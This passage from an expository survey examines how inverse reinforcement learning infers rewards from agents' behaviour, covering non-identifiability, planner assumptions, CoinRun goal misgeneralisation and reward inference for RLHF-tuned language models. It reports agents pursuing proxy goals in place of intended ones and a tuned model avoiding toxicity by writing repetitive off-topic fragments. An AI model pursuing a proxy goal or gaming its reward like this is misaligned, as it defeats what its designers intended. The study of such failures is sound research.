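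Designers usually train networks with a constant discount factor, so hyperbolic discounting is a bigger problem for inferring what people want than for explaining trained networks. But the theorems also cover an agent that gives full weight to rewards up to some number of steps ahead and ignores later ones, which may be closer to how a network with limited foresight behaves. The training code shows which discount the algorithm used, but not how far ahead the resulting policy effectively looks.

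### When the planner is unknown

So far the analyst has known the planner and needed to find only the reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where both are unknown. They had human behaviour in mind, since people depart from rationality in systematic ways that random noise does not describe. In their model, a planner is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so a person's planner includes all of their biases. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward. The observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so watching for longer would not help.

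Every possible reward is compatible with every policy, because for any reward we can choose a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Here are some compatible planner-reward pairs for an agent in the original corridor, with what each predicts if someone moves the coin.

| Planner | Reward | Move from cell 2 if the coin is in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 for reaching the coin | Left |
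| Minimises total reward | −1 for reaching the coin | Left |
| Always moves right | 0 for everything | Right |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Right |

Moving the coin separates the top two pairs from the bottom two. But an observer who knows the agent's complete policy, including its response to every position of the coin, can rewrite the bottom two to match that policy. The planner that ignores rewards would return the policy, and the greedy planner would use the trivial reward for following it.

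The top two pairs produce the same behaviour in every environment, because minimising a negated reward is the same as maximising the original. No experiment on the agent's behaviour can tell them apart, so the analyst has to decide beforehand how likely each planner is.

Which of the two pairs is right makes no difference to predicting the agent, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help a person get what they want, since one pair implies that the person is seeking the coin and the other that they are failing to avoid it. A policy's *regret* is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward that has not been ruled out is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward.

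Preferring the simplest compatible pair does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A little extra code can make that program run the planner on the reward and output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A little extra code can also turn a description of the policy into the planner that ignores rewards, or into the greedy planner with the trivial reward, so these degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Negating both the planner and the reward also adds very little code, so the pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one.

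They also argue that, for people, the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. For example, a sensible account of the gym-goer has to classify going home as a lapse. The policy specifies only that the person went home, so the classification is extra information.

The argument is partly informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily.

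The claim that the sensible pair is more complex may also not hold for a competent agent with a simple goal. The shortest program for a coin-seeking policy might itself contain a planner and a reward for the coin. The degenerate pair would then be the same program plus an instruction to ignore any other reward, so the two pairs would be about equally long and simplicity would give no reason to prefer either. Orseau and colleagues found a similar limit when they allowed their devices to include every computable rule.

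Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that the analyst cannot learn from observation. They compare this with David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they share such assumptions.

### Fixing part of the planner

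Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept that some assumptions are unavoidable but want the analyst to choose them openly. They describe a planner by a list of parameters, such as the reward, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about its environment. The analyst fixes some of these and infers the rest from behaviour. Ordinary IRL is the special case where the analyst fixes everything but the reward. The analyst can also fix the reward and infer how the agent departs from perfect rationality in pursuing it.

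In their main example, the inferred parameters are *flexibility*, how readily the agent departs from its default choices to get more reward; *optimism*, how far its beliefs about the environment lean towards favourable ones; and *adaptivity*, how readily it changes its beliefs when evidence surprises it. They interpret the results instrumentally, as an "as-if" account of behaviour and not as a theory of what happens in anyone's brain.

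In one simulation, doctors ordered tests for a disease that half of the patients had. Each test reduced the doctor's reward by 1 and was correct 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis added 10, and a wrong one subtracted 36. When every test came back positive, an unbiased doctor declared the patient ill after three tests, while two biased doctors each did so after two. One was too optimistic and treated the tests as more informative than they were. The other read the evidence correctly but was not adaptive enough and settled for less of it.

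Jarrett and colleagues first applied Bayesian IRL, assuming a rational planner. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.60 times the reward for a correct one, but the IRL estimates were 2.70 times (± 0.31) for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 times (± 0.29) for the other. Two different biases therefore appeared as the same mistaken preference, a relative lack of concern about errors. When the researchers fixed the reward at its true value and inferred the biases instead, they could tell the doctors apart. However, the conditions were favourable, because both doctors were generated from the family of planners being fitted, and an analyst seldom knows the true reward.

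Nobody could check the answer for real doctors. Jarrett and colleagues used the same Alzheimer's records as Hüyük and colleagues and assumed a reward of −1 for each brain scan and 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain of a diagnosis. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the doctors' optimism was 0.26 over all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75, and for patients with a genetic risk factor. Jarrett and colleagues say that this caution fits medical knowledge of these risk factors. But doctors may also care more about being certain with high-risk patients. Because the method held the reward fixed, such a difference in values would have appeared as a difference in bias. This would be the reverse of the error that IRL made with the simulated doctors.

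### When the assumed planner is wrong

A small error in the planner can appear as an extra goal. Suppose an agent in the corridor wants only the coin but presses the wrong button 20% of the time in either cell. The analyst assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$ and considers only rewards for moving into cell 2 and into cell 3. An 80% chance of moving right implies a gap of ln(4)/10 ≈ 0.139 between the action values in each cell. But a reward for the coin alone makes the gap in cell 2 about twice as large as the one in cell 1. To make the gaps equal, the analyst has to infer rewards of 1.39 for cell 3 and 0.14 for cell 2.

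The inferred reward for cell 2 is an artefact of assuming the wrong planner, but it fits the data exactly, so collecting more runs would only make the analyst more confident in it. If someone then walled off the coin, this reward function would predict that the agent keeps returning to the middle of the corridor, although the agent has no reason to. The same thing may have happened with MacDermott and colleagues' policies on the windy cliff.

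Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some error of this kind is inevitable when IRL is applied to people. Avoiding it would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Most IRL methods instead assume some form of noisy optimality. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate planner gives a mostly accurate reward or a slight error can ruin the inference.

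Experiments suggest that how much a mistaken assumption distorts the inferred reward depends on the mistake. Chan and colleagues tried inverse reinforcement learning with many models of human bias. They found that a wrong model of how people plan can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes about which options the agent was choosing between and found that the consequences are sometimes catastrophic. Viano and colleagues studied mistaken models of the environment and proposed an algorithm designed to tolerate them better.

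Another approach is to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but concluded that this faces significant practical challenges. With trained networks, an analyst could train many agents on known rewards, learn how their behaviour relates to those rewards, and apply the result to a new agent. This assumes that each agent pursues the reward it was trained on. If some of them were like the CoinRun agent, the analyst would be learning the planner from incorrect labels.

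## Whether non-uniqueness defeats reward explanations

An analyst who names one reward when many fit the behaviour seems to be claiming more than the evidence supports. We can state the objection in steps:

1. Explaining an agent's behaviour by a reward means giving the reason why it acts as it does.
2. Two incompatible reasons cannot both be the reason for the same behaviour.
3. The agent's behaviour supports several incompatible rewards equally well.
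4. So the behaviour does not justify giving any one of these rewards as the explanation.

In the original CoinRun levels, the agent's behaviour is equally consistent with a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end. A third function that rewards both fits just as well, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the agent wants one or both.

A defender of reward explanations can deny that such explanations give the agent's reason, show that some of the rival rewards are the same goal written differently, or collect more evidence.

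### Describing behaviour without giving the reason

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, whether a person has a particular belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a particular virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like whether they have style or talent. Dennett tries to combine the two views, holding that belief is objective but that an observer can detect it only by taking the intentional stance.

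The objection from non-uniqueness assumes that two incompatible reward functions cannot both correctly explain an agent's behaviour. That would follow if inferring a reward were like diagnosing a virus, since incompatible diagnoses cannot both be right. But an analyst who says only that an agent acts *as if* it had a certain reward is describing its behaviour, much as a critic describes a painter's style. Two critics can describe the same style differently without either being wrong, so this analyst rejects the objection's first premise.

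Philosophers have long argued that interpretations of people are ambiguous in the same way. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The linguist could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and adjust the translations of other expressions to compensate. Both translations would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and Quine held that no further fact makes one of them correct. Similarly, an analyst can attribute a different reward to an agent and still fit its behaviour by also attributing a different planner.

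Donald Davidson compared this indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett goes further in *Real Patterns*. He thinks two interpretations of a person could differ substantially, and even predict different behaviour, without any deeper fact to decide between them. The interpreters would disagree about which parts of the behaviour were pattern and which were noise. For instance, one might say that an agent collects coins and treat its visits to corners as errors, while another says that it explores corners and treats the coins it collects as accidents. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett also accepts some indeterminacy and corrects Dennett's impression that he didn't.

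On this view, an analyst may use either of two equally good rewards as a summary. But two rewards that fit the original CoinRun levels equally well may not describe the agent equally well, because they can predict different behaviour on untested levels. Dennett's argument applies to interpretations that stay about equally good however much we observe. The philosopher of science McAllister raises the related, more general problem of how to tell whether a particular pattern in data is evidence of something in the world. An as-if reward is therefore justified only if it predicts new behaviour, and the first reply does not show that it will.

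### Rewards that differ only in how they are written

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *representational unidentifiability* for ambiguity that no experiment could remove. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, in tasks that never end. In this setting, rescaling a reward or adding a constant leaves the incentives unchanged, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh propose always writing a reward in the second form, with the worst state at 0 and the best at 1. They prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when this standard form is the same for both. (To infer a reward, they also have to assume that the agent is not indifferent between states.)

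If rewards can depend on transitions, potential shaping allows many more versions of the same goal, some of them very hard to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search among these versions for one that people can understand:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \,\sim\, r} J(\hat r)$$

Here $\hat r \sim r$ means that the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, and $J$ is a function that should be low for readable rewards. One choice of $J$ is the average absolute value of the reward, which favours rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The method adjusts the potentials by gradient descent until $J$ stops falling. It only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it also works when that reward is an opaque neural network.

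The corridor example shows why the choice of cost matters. The table gives three versions of the same reward, with a discount of 0.9. The first is the confusing one that seemed to favour the middle cell.

| Move | Confusing version | Reward for the coin | Version with the lowest average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in cell 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Right in cell 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Left in cell 2 | −5 | 0 | −0.19 |
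| Right in cell 2, to the coin | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total size | 13.5 | 1 | 0.28 |

The version with the lowest cost is a list of penalties for wrong moves, and the reader learns nothing from it about the coin. If the corridor has eight or more cells before the coin, the total size of the penalties exceeds 1, and the reward for the coin has the lower cost instead. Jenner and Gleave recognise that no single cost function captures readability and suggest showing people the best version under each of several.

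The method was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. In one environment, the reward was 1 at a goal square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. When this reward was disguised by adding shaping, either based on the distance to the goal or chosen at random, the method recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular diagonal path to the goal, even though that reward was nonzero in most places.

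The results were much worse for rewards learned from data. A reward learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour stayed noisy, and one inferred by adversarial IRL differed from the true reward by more than shaping could correct. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that neither method had learned a shaped version of the true reward. If so, the simplified reward is still useful, because the remaining irregularities are more likely to be real errors than effects of shaping. They judged readability by inspecting plots, so we do not know how much simplification helps other readers.

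An analyst can also report only what all the versions share, without choosing one. Skalse and colleagues regard ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. For example, all three versions in the table imply that going straight to the coin from cell 2 is worth 0.19 more than stepping back first.

These methods remove apparent conflicts between rewards, so they weaken the third premise. But they cannot make a reward for the coin equivalent to a reward for reaching the right-hand end, since those goals lead to different behaviour when the coin moves.

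### Observing the agent in chosen environments

Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, because a suitable experiment can reduce it. In one of their examples, an agent takes the shortest path through a maze to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this does not lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can show that y attracts the agent. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some idea of how much more it values x.

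Amin and Singh describe a procedure for an experimenter who can change the effects of every action at will. It starts with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other member of the pair, which eliminates half the candidates in each environment. Another tournament finds the worst state. In every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent either stay there or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state, with probability $p$, or to the worst state otherwise.

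Suppose the rewards for being in cells 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor are 0, 0.3 and 1. In cell 2, the agent accepts the gamble at $p = 0.5$, refuses it at 0.25 and accepts it at 0.375. The reward for cell 2 must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.375, and each further choice halves the range. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so a task with 100 states needs about 21 environments to measure every reward to within 0.01.

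Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they ran simulations in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Their algorithm chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible reward functions as it could. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. An analyst restricted to one maze had an error of more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried.

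These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally in every maze, which requires it to know where the walls are, and that its reward depends only on the state. The second assumption accounts for much of the results because it excludes redistribution between next states and nearly all potential shaping.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if an agent follows a maximum-entropy planner, an analyst can recover its reward up to an added constant by observing its behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Only the second option is practical for a trained network, because an analyst can't directly adjust the network's discount factor, and retraining with a new one would produce a different network, perhaps with a different goal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement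 Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce the ambiguity, aiming to generalise to new ones.

Software is a much better subject for these experiments than people. A person who runs 25 mazes learns from the early ones, gets tired, and may start guessing what the experimenter wants. A frozen network without memory begins each maze in the same condition. An analyst can run a thousand copies at once, or repeat a level with only the coin moved. The network must still detect each change, as the unfamiliar wall showed.

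### Moving the coin

We can apply this reply to the two rewards that agree in the original corridor. Suppose the coin is in cell 1, the agent starts in cell 2, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end. As before, the reward for the coin then predicts a move to the left, and the other reward predicts a move to the right.

Suppose the agent presses the wrong button 20% of the time. A thousand runs in the original corridor don't change the odds between the two rewards, because both predict the same moves. When the coin is in cell 1, the rewards predict different moves, so a single move to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five separate runs that all go left multiply them by 4⁵, or about 1,000.

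*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of levels that can provide such evidence. It compares a true goal with a *proxy goal* that the agent might pursue instead. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. The original corridor is non-distinguishing, and the one with the coin in cell 1 is distinguishing.

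Training can leave the agent's goal unsettled. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that 1% of the training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy. A policy that ignores the true goal can still come within 0.01 of the best possible average return, so training that stops that close to the best could produce it. Training need not produce such a policy, and Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped a lot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose continuing to train on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best return. In their grid worlds, methods based on this idea resisted proxy goals better than standard training did, though not always. An analyst could use a similar search after training to find the levels where two candidate rewards disagree most.

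The CoinRun experiment applied the moved-coin test to a real network. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, none of which could distinguish a reward for the coin from a reward for reaching the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent's behaviour counted strongly against a reward for the coin. Letting the agent pass through the end wall then ruled out the wall as its destination. Both tests only required situations where the candidate rewards of interest led to different predictions, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to settle every ambiguity in the reward.

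In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and was then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. A reward for reaching yellow things and a reward for reaching lines had fitted its training equally well. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, after excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there.

Langosco and colleagues also used the method from *Agents and Devices* to check whether an agent that heads for the wrong place still looks goal-directed. They wrote paths for a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent went to where the goal used to be. The negative log-likelihood was 14.1 for the agent description and 30 for the device description, so the agent description was far more probable. For paths that wandered at random after a change in the starting position, the figures were 72 for the agent description and 69 for the device description,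 which favoured the device description. The paths were artificial, but they show that a failed prediction about the coin need not mean that the agent has no goal.

A later attempt to fix the CoinRun problem made use of the ambiguity. The method in *CoinRun* produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right, and a person then chose between images that scored highly under each. A new agent trained on the chosen reward got the moved coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates and 59.13% for the standard agent. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check. The person was also choosing the reward that the designers intended. An analyst explaining the *standard* agent would have to choose the reward that fits its behaviour, and would pick the one for reaching the right.

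### Predicting choices that nobody has tested

Ruling out a wrong reward function is easier than finding one that explains behaviour across many situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, attempted the harder task with 108 agents. Each agent had learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and most had then trained on another object in a second stage. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, for a total of nearly three million episodes.

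They then gave every object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

If an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time, and a ring over a plus sign 73% of the time, then the cross's score is 1 higher than the ring's, and the ring's is 1 higher than the plus sign's. The model must then predict that the agent will choose the cross over the plus sign 88% of the time. If the agent preferred the plus sign, no set of scores could fit all three choices. The scores are not unique, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every prediction the same, but those predictions can still be wrong.

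Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs. The training reward had not determined these preferences, because none of the agents in this analysis had trained with more than one object in a maze.

According to the scores, agents also continued to value features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not share them. An analyst who looked up only the most recent training reward would miss this. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. A general rule about which features networks prefer would therefore have been wrong in one of these cases.

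This is some of the best evidence that a simple reward can predict a network's choices beyond its training, although each object in a held-out pair had appeared in other pairs and all the mazes followed the same rules. Brown and Young also did not compare the scores with a decision tree. We can read a score as the value of reaching an object or as part of a rule for choosing between objects, and both readings predict the same choices.

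### Are input-output accounts any better?

Non-uniqueness also affects input-output accounts. The rules "always move right" and "move towards the coin" fit the same records equally well until the moved-coin test separates them. If that equal fit were enough to disqualify an explanation, it would disqualify these rules as well as the rewards.

Saliency maps have the same problem, since they depend on what the analyst uses to replace missing information. Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the CoinRun critic and found that the end wall was at least as prominent as the coin. They concluded that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin. To test whether it had one, they had to compare the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin.

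Input-output accounts have one advantage over reward explanations. An analyst who knows the complete policy knows how the agent acts in every state, but many reward functions still fit that policy. For a frozen network without memory, the complete policy also predicts how the network will act under new rules, because the same input always gives the same action probabilities, whereas a reward function can wrongly predict that the network will adapt to swapped controls.

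People can only read a summary of a large network's policy, so the policy's advantage over an inferred reward is greatest for an analyst who can run the network on the input in question. Someone who needs a short description that covers untested inputs still has to choose between rival accounts, whether or not those accounts mention goals.

### Which purposes survive

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on how the rival rewards differ and on what the explanation is for.

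| How the rivals differ | Same predictions in unseen states? | Same predictions under new rules? | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scale | Yes | Yes | Use a standard scale |
| Potential shaping over transitions | Yes | Yes, with the same discount | Choose a readable version or compare whole paths |
| Redistribution between next states | Yes | Often not | Observe the agent under other rules |
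| They agree only in the levels observed | Not always | Not always | Test a level where they disagree |
| Both the reward and the planner are reversed | Yes | Yes | Use assumptions or evidence from inside the network |

The only ambiguity in the table that affects predictions of actions in unseen states is between rewards that agree in the observed levels. Moving the coin removes one such ambiguity, though others may remain. Predicting behaviour under new rules is harder because redistribution also matters. In both cases, an analyst can use the predictions that all the plausible rewards share and report where their predictions differ.

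Giving people a usable explanation takes more care. Simplifying the reward can stop readers from misinterpreting single entries, such as the 4.5 for entering the middle cell. It does not help with the reversed planner, because "it tries to avoid the coin and always fails" is as easy to understand as "it seeks the coin". Most people would dismiss the first explanation, but they would be relying on an assumption that the agent is competent rather than on anything they had observed.

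The objection is strongest against claims about what causes the behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot justify the claim that an agent moves right *because* it values moving right, however many environments the analyst tries, since a network that merely stored its responses could behave the same way. The CoinRun experiments give good grounds for predicting that the agent will run past a coin in similar levels, but not for saying that it represents moving right as a goal.

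## Inferred rewards for language models

Most of the agents discussed so far act in games or grid worlds, where an analyst can list the actions and simulate their effects. A language model chooses from thousands of *tokens* (words or parts of words) at every step, so inferring a reward from its text is harder. However, developers often tune language models on an explicit reward, and researchers who do the tuning themselves can compare an inferred reward with the one they used.

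### Text generation as a decision problem

In the most direct formulation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action adds one token. *rePIRL* (2026), which uses IRL to train models rather than to explain them, uses this setup and gives each token its own reward. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so redistributing reward between possible next states adds no ambiguity. Potential shaping can still change the rewards without changing the best way to write. For example, a reward of 1 for a polite reply could arrive with the last token or in instalments along the way. The reward that Xie and colleagues found for the word "whose" could therefore change a great deal without changing which summaries were best.

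Most attempts to explain language models with inferred rewards treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action, so the episode ends after one step. This makes inference much easier, because there is no planning or discount factor to model. But a one-step reward only ranks the options in each state, so it cannot predict when an agent will take a worse option now to reach a better outcome later.

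The usual way to tune a chatbot on a reward is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Recovering this training reward from the tuned model's replies is evidence that an IRL method works. The model may still pursue something other than the training reward, as the CoinRun agent did.

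### The log-ratio reward

Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a *reference model*, which is a copy from before the tuning. For a prompt $x$ and replies $y$, the tuning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the *KL divergence* between the two models. It is 0 when they are identical and positive otherwise.

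To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp(R(x,y)/\lambda)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

If we substitute this for $R$ in the first formula, the quantity to maximise becomes $\lambda \ln Z(x)$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the divergence 0. The training reward is therefore a constant times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues based a popular tuning method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), on this relationship.

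Suppose a prompt asks for an adjective to describe a neighbour, the reward is −1 for an insult and 1 for anything else, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Reply | Probability before tuning | Training reward | Probability after tuning | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horrible | 0.60 | −1 | 0.17 | −1.27 |
| Pleasant | 0.30 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Productive | 0.10 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The tuned model writes "pleasant" three times as often as "productive", but so did the reference model. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities is therefore the same for both words, which separates the effect of tuning from what the model already did. This log ratio is 0.27 below the training reward in every row, and the gap is the term that depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward for every reply to this prompt would produce exactly the same tuned model, so its reward cannot be compared between conversations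 by observing its behaviour.

Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute the log ratio without an IRL algorithm. But the calculation also works for a model that learned by copying essays, without any reward. Like the trivial reward, the log ratio restates the policy, so it explains the policy only if we can describe the ratio more simply. In the table, "−1 for an insult and 1 otherwise" is simpler than a list of log ratios, and we can also use it to make predictions about adjectives not in the list.

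The relationship also holds only if tuning found the best policy. If the developers stopped early, the log ratio reflects the policy that tuning reached, which may differ from the one the training reward favoured.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied IRL to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that had been tuned to write less toxic (abusive or offensive) text. The training reward was a toxicity classifier. The paper's method, maximum margin IRL, looks for a reward that scores non-toxic text from the tuned model above toxic text from the original model by a clear gap. This reward is a weighted sum of the features that the original model uses to represent a text.

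The inferred rewards were tested on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic comments from a public dataset, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The paper's abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the detailed results give 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one.

These figures measure how well the reward detects toxicity, not how well it explains the tuned model. According to Joselowitz and colleagues, the inferred rewards slightly outperformed the training reward on this test. A perfect copy would have repeated the training reward's mistakes, so the higher score means the two disagree somewhere. The fitting procedure also makes a high score likely. Each round used 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences, and a network that learns to separate such sentences will detect toxicity whatever goal the tuned model has. The result still depended somewhat on the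 tuned model, since accuracy fell to about 50% for a 70-million-parameter model whose tuning had gone badly.

Joselowitz and colleagues then tuned new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, this lowered the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts from 12.38% to 6.15%, while tuning on the original reward lowered it to 6.71%. For the larger model, the original tuning had lowered the probability only from 23.65% to 22.16%, so there was little change in behaviour for an inferred reward to explain.

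Joselowitz and colleagues also examined non-identifiability. They ran 60 rounds of fitting for the smaller model, each of which produced a version of its reward. Eight of these versions classified text about equally well, but some gave large rewards to non-toxic text, while others gave large penalties to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues call this "a strength", because each version might reflect a different human preference, and a developer could choose between or combine them.

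Much of this variety may come from the choice of zero point. One reward inferred from the smaller model averaged 11.06 for non-toxic text and 1.07 for toxic text, so it appears to reward non-toxic text. Subtracting 10 from every score changes the averages to 1.06 and −8.93, so the reward now appears to punish toxic text, although it ranks the texts in the same order. Inferred rewards that rank texts differently do conflict, but they need not reflect different human values, because the model had only one training reward.

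The inferred reward is not easy to interpret, either. Joselowitz and colleagues chose a weighted sum so that people could interpret the weights, but in their experiments the weights apply to a network's internal features, which have no names. The reward, like the log ratio, therefore does not provide a simpler description of the model's behaviour.

### Learning from failures and measuring uncertainty

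Two later studies by members of the same group at Imperial College London try to reduce the ambiguity. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs of replies that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They call these pairs failures and add a second component to the reward that must separate the two replies in each pair by a larger gap. One version identifies failures from toxicity labels, while the other uses only the gap between the two scores.

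They tuned four small models, collected 20,000 pairs of replies for each, and compared their method with maximum margin and maximum entropy IRL. The table gives results for Pythia-410M. The *F1* score measures how well the inferred reward classifies text, with 1 being perfect. The *STARC* distance measures how far the inferred reward is from the training reward after adjusting the scale and zero point of both. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for an exact reversal.

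| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from score gaps | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from score gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier, in the last row, is further from the training reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that the version using score gaps has the lowest distance, but their figures show the opposite. An analyst who picked the reward that agreed best with people's labels would have picked one of the worst matches for the training reward.

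Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring larger gaps in reward shrinks the set of rewards that fit the data. However, doubling a reward doubles all its gaps, so any reward that already ranks every pair correctly can be scaled up to meet the stricter requirement without changing its ranking. Unless something else limits the size of the rewards, most of the rival rankings remain possible.

A 360-million-parameter model produced about 6% toxic output when tuned on the failure-aware reward, 9% when tuned on a standard IRL reward and 4% when tuned on the training reward. The failure-aware method may therefore be useful for retraining models, but a reward can be a good training target without closely matching the original reward.

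Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian IRL to estimate how uncertain the reward remains given the data. They start with a wide range of possible reward weights and update it over five rounds of data, for models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In their detailed results for a model with 1 billion parameters, the range narrowed in every round. But they considered only rewards that are weighted sums of a reply's features and do not depend on the prompt. Such a reward cannot represent a preference for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. If the right reward is outside the range at the start, more data will narrow the range around a wrong reward.

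Uncertainty about the reward was greater for texts less like those used in fitting, with a correlation of 0.989. This is a useful warning sign, but the form of the reward makes a high correlation likely, because errors in the weights change the reward more when a text's features are far from average.

In the retraining test, a model tuned on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive fragments that often went off topic. Models tuned on rewards from later rounds stayed fluent and became about as non-toxic as models tuned on the training reward. Tuning a model on an inferred reward can therefore expose faults that a comparison of existing replies misses.

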